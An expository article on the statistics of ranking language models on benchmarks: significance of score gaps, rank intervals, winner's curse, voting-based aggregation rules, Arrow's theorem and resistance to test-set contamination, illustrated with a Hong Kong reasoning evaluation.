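Suppose each answer is simply right or wrong. If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions and their errors are independent, the gap between them stands out at the usual 95% level when

$$|p_1 - p_2| > 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The 95% level means that two equally good models would produce a gap this large in only about one comparison in twenty. For accuracies of 96% and 94%, the top of the fraction is 0.0384 + 0.0564 = 0.0948. Solving for $n$ gives

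$$n > \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.0948}{0.02^2} \approx 910$$

Halving the gap to one point quadruples the requirement, to about 3,600. The table gives the smallest gap that stands out, in percentage points.

| Questions | Both models near 95% | Both models near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.5 | 19.6 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 3,000 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Even with 910 questions, a test will miss a true two-point gap about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below two points as above. Detecting the gap four times in five takes about 1,860 questions.

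It is a common mistake to treat two models as tied because their separate error bars overlap. On 950 questions, a score of 96% has a 95% interval from 94.8% to 97.2%, and a score of 94% has one from 92.5% to 95.5%. These intervals overlap, yet the difference between the scores is just significant at the 5% level. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns against reading such an overlap as a tie and recommends computing an interval for the difference.

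### When both models answer the same questions

Models on a leaderboard normally answer the same questions, and they often fail on the same hard ones. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only model A gets right and $c$ the share that only model B gets right. The gap is $b - c$, and the requirement becomes

$$n > \frac{1.96^2 \left(b + c - (b-c)^2\right)}{(b-c)^2}$$

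The more questions both models get wrong, the smaller $b$ and $c$ become, and the fewer questions the comparison needs. In each row below, A scores 96% and B scores 94%.

| Both wrong | Only A right | Only B right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% (independent errors) | 5.76% | 3.76% | 910 |
| 3% | 3% | 1% | 380 |
| 4% (B misses everything A misses) | 2% | 0% | 190 |

The bottom figure of 190 questions is too low. With that many, the models would disagree on only about four, all in A's favour, and four flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. Passing the 95% level takes six such disagreements, which requires about 300 questions. The formulas assume that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the models disagree on so few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation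 suits benchmarks with thousands of questions but fails on small, specialised ones.

### The Hong Kong scores

The top three models in basic logic scored 97 (o3), 96 and 95. If each question is marked right or wrong and errors are independent, it would take about 740 questions to distinguish o3's lead over third place from chance, and about 2,600 to distinguish its lead over second. 蒋 and colleagues publish no error bars or question count, but 2,600 questions seems unlikely, since the students would have had to mark more than 90,000 answers.

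The formula fits these scores only loosely because answers could earn partial credit. For a given average, marks vary most when every answer gets either everything or nothing, so partial credit reduces the noise from the choice of questions. At an average of 95%, all-or-nothing marking has a standard deviation of about 22 points per question. If the real figure were 5 points, about 50 questions would be enough to establish a two-point gap. The students' judgement would then matter more, and if different students marked different models, a slight difference in strictness could account for the whole lead.

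The reversal between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is much less likely to be due to chance than the order of the top three. o3 led by 13 points in basic logic and trailed by 7 in contextual reasoning. Even under the all-or-nothing formula, about 40 questions would be enough to establish the first gap and about 160 the second. The test is therefore better evidence that the two models have different strengths than that o3 is the best of the 36 at logic.

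蒋 and colleagues also sort the models into five tiers by composite score. Tiers suit this kind of uncertainty better than exact ranks, though the text of their report doesn't describe a statistical test for the boundaries between tiers.

### Logic tests that no longer separate the best models

Small gaps between models are now common in logic tests. *HyperLogic* tested three leading models on 200 questions from each of seven existing benchmarks. On five of the seven, the models scored within three points of one another.

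| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 1 |
| SATBench | 98.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 2 |
| FOLIO | 84.5 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 3 |
| ZebraLogic | 98.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 3 |
| DivLogicEval | 79.5 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 6 |
| LogicBench | 77.5 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 19 |
| Multi-LogiEval | 69.0 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 24 |

The first five benchmarks are weak evidence that the ranking is unstable. Each of the three models leads or shares the lead on at least one of them, but those leads are only one to six questions out of 200. The models rank in the same order on the two benchmarks with wide gaps.

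Models already score close to the maximum on three of the benchmarks. FOLIO's problem is errors in the dataset. An earlier audit found mistakes in 42.5% of its translations into formal logic, and correcting the answers changed models' accuracy by 11 to 23 points, far more than the 1.5 points separating the three models. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't remove these errors.

The makers of *HyperLogic* responded with harder problems. AI agents rewrote puzzles by logic students to make them longer and more tangled, and a model gets credit for a problem only if it answers every part correctly. On the resulting Base set, the same three models scored 77.6%, 45.6% and 51.8%, a spread of 32 points. (GLM ran out of space before giving a usable answer in 99 of its 585 attempts, which counted as wrong.)

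GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored at least 16 points higher than the other five models, well above the 9 or so needed for a lead on 195 problems to mean more than chance. Sol's 3.4-point lead over Opus is too small to rank one above the other. These two models also produced the formal translations behind the answer key. A human expert checked the translations, but any misreading that both models shared and the expert missed would count in their favour.

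### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the range of places a model could hold, which error bars on scores don't show directly. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build one by testing every pair of models and counting the significant differences. Suppose that, out of 15 models, two are significantly better than model X and nine are significantly worse. X can't be higher than third or lower than sixth, so its interval is 3 to 6. Because each model takes part in many tests, Neuhof and Benjamini apply a correction that makes each test stricter.

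They used MMLU, with 15 models, 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 ways of wording the prompt. That makes 570,000 answers per model. The test for each pair of models divides the average gap $\bar{d}$ by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of units and $s$ measures how much the gap varies between them. The choice of unit affects the uncertainty but not the average gap.

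| Unit | Number of units | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 570,000 | Clearly separate models |
| One prompt wording | 100 | Much the same |
| One subject | 57 | Overlap; three models could each be fourth |

Treating every answer as a separate unit gives a ranking with very little uncertainty, but only for this set of questions and prompts. Treating subjects as the units allows for a new subject favouring another model. Suppose the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 8 points across subjects. With 57 subjects, the average gap must be about 2.1 points to be distinguishable from chance, no matter how many questions each subject contains.

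The smaller number of subjects doesn't explain the wider intervals, because the results for prompts stayed the same when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 prompts. They conclude that variation between subjects is substantial, and that anyone naming a top model needs to account for it.

Within a single subject, the study treated questions or prompts as units, and questions varied more than prompts. A model could clearly be the best in one subject but not in another. In clinical knowledge the models fell into several distinct groups, while in virology almost all were equivalent. By the study's definition, 27 of the 57 subjects hardly separated the models.

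A statistically significant lead can still be too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a difference of more than two points, rank intervals overlapped even when they used single answers as the unit of analysis. The 95% guarantee on their main intervals applies to each model separately, so identifying the winner after seeing the results requires wider intervals that cover all the models at once.

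Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, extend the method to predict a model's place on a new task. They take the model's rank intervals on the existing tasks, sort the upper and lower ends, and cut off the extremes. The extension assumes the new task comes from the same population as the old ones and needs many tasks to work well.

The Hong Kong test has only five published component scores. With 95% intervals for each, the method could guarantee at most about a 62% chance of covering the true place, and only by using the full range of places. For o3, that range would run from first to at least joint 29th out of 36.

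### A leading group instead of a leader

The two-model formula assumes that someone chose the pair before seeing the scores. A leaderboard puts the highest score first, which favours lucky models as well as good ones. If ten models would all score 80% in the long run, the highest score among them on 500 questions would average nearly 83%, assuming independent errors.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the winner's curse, which makes the top score too high, on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random tasks and ranking the models again. The estimated error in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It was largest on a set of just 50 instruction-following tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the top tier. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in their top tier.

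On SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first with a score of 79.2%, which was about 0.9 points too high. Each had an 80% rank interval from first to sixth, and 13 of the 173 systems shared the top tier. With 95% intervals, that tier grew to 24 systems. The record score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

To avoid errors caused by near-ties, Xu and colleagues drew about 270 tasks each time instead of 500. This probably makes the intervals somewhat too wide for systems that really differ. Halving the expected inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks.

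Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *UnityBench-Mini3D*, which tests AI agents on 77 tasks in the Unity game engine. They tested 32 combinations of a model and the software it works through. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 72.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 71.8% and Grok 4.5 with 71.2%. The researchers then drew 100,000 new sets of 77 tasks from the original ones, allowing repeats and keeping the mix of task types.

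Sol came first in only 31.7% of these sets, but it was in the top three in 78.5%. The first-place model was one of the original top three in 79.8% of them. The benchmark is therefore much better at identifying a leading group than at ordering the models within it.

These figures account only for the choice of tasks, not for differences between runs, because each agent attempted each task once. Resampling can also understate uncertainty about ranks when models are equally good. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with tied models, resampled intervals contained the true rank only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests.

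## Would another way of combining scores give a more stable order?

No aggregation rule gives a more stable order in every respect. Rules that use ranks instead of scores can make it harder for a developer to reach first place by training on the test questions. But under many of them, adding a new model can change the order of the models already ranked. The choice of rule also affects which model comes first. Five reasonable rules applied to the Hong Kong scores put five different models in first or joint first place.

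### Tasks as voters

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies it to leaderboards by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Each task's ballot lists the models in order of their scores on that task.

Three common rules use only these ballots:

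- Pairwise majority compares two models at a time. The one that ranks higher on more tasks beats the other.
- The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats on a task and adds up the points over all tasks. In a list of 36 models, first place on a task earns 35 points and last place earns none.
- Mean win rate is the share of its opponents that a model beats on a task, averaged over the tasks.

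If model $m$ beats $b_t(m)$ of its $n-1$ opponents on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{Borda}(m) = \sum_t b_t(m), \qquad \text{win rate}(m) = \frac{\text{Borda}(m)}{T(n-1)}$$

The two differ only by a constant factor, so without ties they produce the same order. Pairwise majority can produce a different one. A model that beats every other model in pairwise contests is called the Condorcet winner.

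### Five rules for the Hong Kong scores

The table compares Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in pairs, using HKU's published scores. It shows which model is ahead on each sub-task and by how many points.

| Sub-task | Flash against Doubao | Pro against Doubao | Pro against Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic logic | Doubao by 11 | Doubao by 7 | Pro by 4 |
| Common sense | Flash by 1 | Doubao by 4 | Flash by 5 |
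| Discipline | Flash by 1 | Pro by 2 | Pro by 1 |
| Decisions | Flash by 1 | Pro by 2 | Pro by 1 |
| Moral | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| **Result** | **Flash, 3 to 1** | **Draw, 2 to 2** | **Pro, 3 to 1** |

If models are compared in pairs, with one vote for each of the five scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash beats the overall winner, Doubao, by three votes to one, with a tie in moral reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was joint fifth overall, beats 33 of the other 35 models and draws with Doubao and Tencent's Hunyuan-T1.

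Flash's victory over Doubao is weak. Flash has three one-point leads and Doubao has one 11-point lead, but majority voting counts all four equally. If chance had reversed one of Flash's leads, the two models would have tied.

These results also don't fit into a ranking. Pro beats Flash and Flash beats Doubao, so Pro should rank above Doubao, but those two draw. Their moral reasoning scores would break the tie, but rounding hides any difference, since all three models have a published score of 87. If Doubao's exact score was slightly higher than Pro's, Doubao beats Pro and the three models form a circle, each beating one and losing to the other. If Pro's was slightly higher, Pro beats Doubao and there is no circle.

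Other rules give other winners:

| Rule | First | Next |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's composite | Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking), 93 | GPT-5 (Auto), 91.5 |
| Borda count, half a point per tie | Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking), 155 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 148 |
| Median of the five scores | Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) and DeepSeek-R1, 92 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, 90 |
| Pairwise wins minus losses | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 33 | Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking), 32 |
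| The same, with the lab's weights as votes | o3, 35 | Doubao 1.5 Pro, 32 |

The last row shows how badly weights and majority voting can combine. Basic logic has half the weight, so a model that is ahead of another in basic logic already has half the votes and can't lose. It draws only if it trails on all four contextual sub-tasks. The first three places are therefore the same as in basic logic alone.

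No model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro in pairwise comparisons, but it comes third by Borda count, with 138.5 points. Borda count uses ranks, which magnify small gaps where scores are crowded together. Gemini's 93 in common sense is four points below Doubao's score, but it loses 17.5 Borda points there because so many models scored between 93 and 97. It loses only 5.5 for its seven-point deficit in basic logic.

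### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based only on rankings has to give something up. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, a rule with at least three tasks and three models can't meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a ranking whatever the ballots are.
- If every task ranks X above Y, so does the overall order.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on any other model. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
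- No single task always decides the overall order.

A small case shows where the difficulty comes from. Three tasks rank three models like this:

| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

Suppose model X beats Y on two of three tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. A rule that treats all tasks alike and all models alike, and compares each pair without regard to the other models, must decide all three comparisons the same way. If it favors the model that wins two tasks, it ranks X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, which is a circle. If it favors the model that wins one task, the circle runs in the other direction.

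The remaining option is to count every two-to-one vote as a tie. That fails when two tasks rank the models X, Y, Z and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. X is above Y on all three tasks, so it must finish above Y. But Z ties with both X and Y, and no ranking can tie Z with two models that aren't tied with each other.

Arrow's full proof also covers rules that treat tasks unequally. The only rules that meet his conditions are those in which one task decides the whole ranking, much as basic logic did under the lab's weights.

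The Borda count and mean win rate never produce cycles, but they violate independence, because adding a model can change the order of the models already ranked. In Zhang and Hardt's example, models P, Q and R are ranked on nine tasks, and then a fourth model, N, is added.

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, N, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, N, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, N |

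Without N, P and Q each have 10 wins over the nine tasks and R has 7. With N, Q has 19 and P has 16 (the paper prints 17, which doesn't affect the order). The order of P and Q on each task hasn't changed, but Q is now ahead overall because it beats N on all nine tasks, while P beats N on only six.

N ranks directly below Q every time, as a slightly weaker version of the same model might. A developer could therefore raise its model's rank on this kind of leaderboard by also submitting a slightly weaker version of it.

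Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a mean of scores, which uses more information than the rankings. Adding a model can't change another model's mean. Unlike ranks, however, a mean is sensitive to the scale of the scores.

### Varied tasks or a stable order

Arrow's theorem gives no idea of how unstable real leaderboards are, so Zhang and Hardt measured it. They began with how much a benchmark's tasks disagree, which they call diversity. If $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over $T$ tasks, $\bar R$ is the average of those sums and $n$ is the number of models,

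$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{T^2(n^3-n)}$$

Diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically, which puts the models' rank sums as far apart as possible, and close to 1 when the rankings are unrelated and the sums are nearly equal. Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have rank sums of 9, 8 and 7 on the four Hong Kong sub-tasks where they don't tie, so their diversity is $1 - 24/384$, or 0.94.

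For leaderboards that average scores, they then replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models without changing their expected order on that task, so it has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. They used a search program to look for the amounts of noise per task that changed the overall order most, keeping as little as 1% of a task's original answers.

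| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that flip | Largest move, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, an earlier version | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

The order was less stable on benchmarks with more varied tasks. Across seven real benchmarks and three artificial or single-task ones used for comparison, the correlation between task diversity and the share of flipped pairs was 0.96.

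These are worst cases found by a search, and few people would cut a task's weight to a hundredth. Even when the search had to keep at least half of each task's answers, 13% of pairs flipped on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's tasks also probably look more diverse than they are, because Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 models out of thousands. Selecting models by their average makes the tasks look more opposed, as it did for the eleven Hong Kong leaders.

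For eleven leaderboards based on win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose addition would reorder them. On more than half of these leaderboards, at least one leading model moved by half the length of the top-fifth list or more. That move can be small on the seven leaderboards that rank image generators. Each has 26 models, so the top fifth is about five, and a move of two places counts as half the list.

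Part of the trade-off follows from the definitions. If all tasks rank the models in the same order, no change of weights can alter the overall order. A leaderboard that repeated one task a hundred times would be perfectly stable, so stability is a poor goal by itself. BBH and MMLU-Pro, a near-duplicate pair on the newer Open LLM Leaderboard, help keep its order steady without adding much information.

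### When majority voting gives a proper ranking

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to cope with every conceivable set of ballots. Real ballots are less varied, and Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, identify three patterns that guarantee a consistent result from pairwise majority:

- Single-peaked ballots. The models can be placed along a line, for example from small to large, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it.
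- Group-separable ballots. Any set of models splits into two groups, and every voter puts one group entirely above the other, though voters may disagree about which.
- Nearly identical ballots, where any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

The guarantee for the first two patterns also needs an odd number of voters. Rankings of three models are single-peaked exactly when one of the models never comes last. The three Hong Kong models fail this test, because Flash is last in basic logic, Pro in common sense, and Doubao on the discipline and decision questions. They also fail the other two conditions, so a circle is possible among them.

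Gordienko and colleagues tested the conditions on results for the 57 subjects of MMLU from HELM, Stanford University's collection of benchmarks. Their voters are different measures of the same answers, such as accuracy, speed and length, so the results don't transfer directly to reasoning tasks. On formal logic questions, they found a circle in which GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length.

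How often majority voting worked depended on how alike the measures were. The table covers sets of three measures.

| Measures used | Single-peaked | Majority gives a consistent ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The top row is unsurprising because the accuracy measures differ mainly in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow in an answer. Many of the model sets also had only three to five models, and larger sets met the conditions less often. Arrow's theorem is therefore easiest to avoid when the voters nearly agree, but the choice of rule also matters least then.

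For harder cases, Gordienko and colleagues recommend running the pairwise contests anyway. If they don't produce a ranking, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it can serve as a shortlist. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems, only four met one of the three conditions, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. Another 21 had a winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist that left out at least one model.

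### Vote'n'Rank

Before today's leaderboards existed, *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed eight voting rules to replace the mean and applied several of them to the public results of GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE.

The clearest change was in the rank of the human baseline, the score for people that leaderboards include for comparison. On GLUE, the mean put it 15th, while the plurality rule, which counts only first places, put it second. The Dowdall rule, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, also put it second. On SuperGLUE, both rules and a count of pairwise wins minus losses put it first.

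People had the best results on several individual tasks, which these rules reward. The Borda count, which gives equal credit for every step up a task's ranking, left GLUE's top four systems in the same order as the mean. The result therefore shows that ranking by average score and ranking by number of tasks won can give very different orders, not that people were second best at language understanding in 2022.

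Each rule had a weakness. Under plurality, 25 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with at least one other. Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of those already ranked. On GLUE this happened about eight times per run under the Borda count, 2.8 times under pairwise wins minus losses, and never under the mean.

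### Training on the test questions

A rule can also be stable in the sense that it is hard to cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who trains a model on some of a benchmark's tasks and gets a perfect score on each of them. The paper calculates how many tasks each model would need to train on to reach first place. The table gives the median over all models on two benchmarks.

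| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |

Mean win rate is by far the hardest method to cheat on both benchmarks, because it caps the reward for each task. Suppose the leader averages 70% over 24 tasks and a cheating model averages 40%. The cheating model scores 100% on each task it has trained on, which is 30 points above the leader's average, and it stays 30 points below on each of the others. It would have to train on half of the tasks, or 12, to match the leader.

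Now suppose that a leaderboard uses win rates, and that the leader beats 95% of its opponents on an average task while the cheat beats 50%. A perfect score raises the cheat's win rate on a task to 100%, which is only 5 points above the leader's, and the cheat is still 45 points behind on every other task. To catch up, it has to train on nine tasks for each one it leaves alone, which means at least 22 of the 24.

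Pairwise majority also uses ranks, but it doesn't have this protection. A model that comes first on half of the tasks at least draws with every rival, and Gordienko and colleagues count that as enough. No model therefore needs to come first on more than 12 of the 24 tasks, or 29 of the 57 subjects. The medians in the table are at these limits. Improving a model's scores on about half of the tasks can likewise raise its median score.

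The typical model in this calculation ranks in the middle of the list, but the developers most tempted to cheat probably have models near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 of the 4,507 models could reach first place by cheating on five or fewer tasks under the arithmetic mean, compared with 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority is the safest of the three by this measure.

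Gordienko and colleagues point out that their assumptions favour cheating. Training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly, and it can make a model worse at other things. If it lifted a model's score to just above its best rival's instead of to 100%, cheating would gain less under the mean, so the mean would look less vulnerable.

Ranks resist this kind of cheating because they ignore the size of each lead, but that also hides the size of honest improvements. If the best competing score on a task is 70%, a model that improves from 60% to 95% gets no more credit than one that improves from 60% to 71%. Adding weaker versions of a model to the comparison can also change the order. HELM first used mean win rate because its tests had different scales. Its 2025 leaderboard for general capabilities switched to mean scores, on the grounds that win rates depend on which models are compared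 and react strongly to small differences.

### Score profiles and weights that readers choose

A leaderboard can also publish the component scores and let readers combine them. In its September 2025 comparison of models on very long documents, Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, published both a mean score and the results for five tasks. GPT-4.1 had the highest mean, 0.588, and led three tasks. Palmyra X5, which ranked fourth by mean score, was best at finding one of several similar passages in a long conversation. Llama 4 Scout, which ranked eighth, was best at summarizing novels.

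The separate columns also show how little the summaries affected the overall mean. Summary scores ranged from 0.110 to 0.176, so going from worst to best added 0.013 to a model's mean, compared with 0.064 on one of the question-answering tasks. The overall order is therefore almost no help to a reader choosing a model for summaries. The summary column doesn't reliably identify the best model either, because Scout led GPT-4.1 by only 0.002 on 100 documents.

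The main drawback of a profile is that each column rests on fewer questions than the total, so chance has more influence on which model leads it, and more columns mean more accidental leaders. A single number is also easier to use, and it loses little when the tasks rank models in nearly the same way. It was a reasonable summary of all 36 models in the Hong Kong evaluation, from o3 to Kimi-k1.5, but not of the top eleven, among which a higher composite score went with slightly worse contextual reasoning.

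Readers could also set the weights. Rofin and colleagues simulated someone who gave 40% of the weight to performance, 30% to efficiency and 30% to fairness when choosing among seven small language models. DeBERTa ranked first on performance but fell to fifth under a weighted Borda count, and the smaller, more efficient DistilBERT came first.

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, go further and let the user choose the questions. Someone who types "immunology" gets a ranking based on matching questions from many benchmarks. Each question is a voter, and a statistical model combines the ballots. It gives model $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$ and assumes that the chance of $i$ coming first in a group is

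$$\frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j}$$

where the sum covers every model in the group. Using all the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, this gave nearly the same order as the mean scores, with a tau of 0.99. On HELM tau was 0.88, and on two collections that mix images and text it was 0.80 and 0.64. With thousands of questions scored in the same way, the choice between ranks and means may hardly matter.

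If users can choose the weights freely, developers can choose weights that favor their own systems. Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE would each be unbeaten in pairwise contests under some set of task weights. Google's T5, for example, would be unbeaten with half the weight on each of two reading tasks and none on the rest. A leaderboard with adjustable weights therefore still needs a published default, fixed before the results come in.

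*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single list but uses its top places to represent users with different preferences. In its example, 60% of users rank six models in alphabetical order, from *a* to *f*, and 40% rank them in reverse. Pairwise votes put *a*, *b* and *c* on top, so 40% of users find their three least favourite models there. A population in which everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c* can produce the same pairwise results, so no rule that uses only the pairwise totals can distinguish the two populations.

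Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for the top $k$ models on a list. No more than $1/k$ of users should prefer any one model outside the top $k$ to all $k$ of them. With $k = 3$, the limit is a third, and the top three fail the test because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of them.

The Hong Kong top three of Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking), GPT-5 (Auto) and o3 fails this test if each of the five scores represents an equal share of users. Gemini 2.5 Flash beats all three in common sense and decision-making, which together would represent 40% of users. Under the lab's weights, those two sub-tasks represent 25% of users, and the top three passes. If Flash replaces GPT-5, the top three passes under both weightings. It then consists of the same three models that can each come first under some balance of logic and context.
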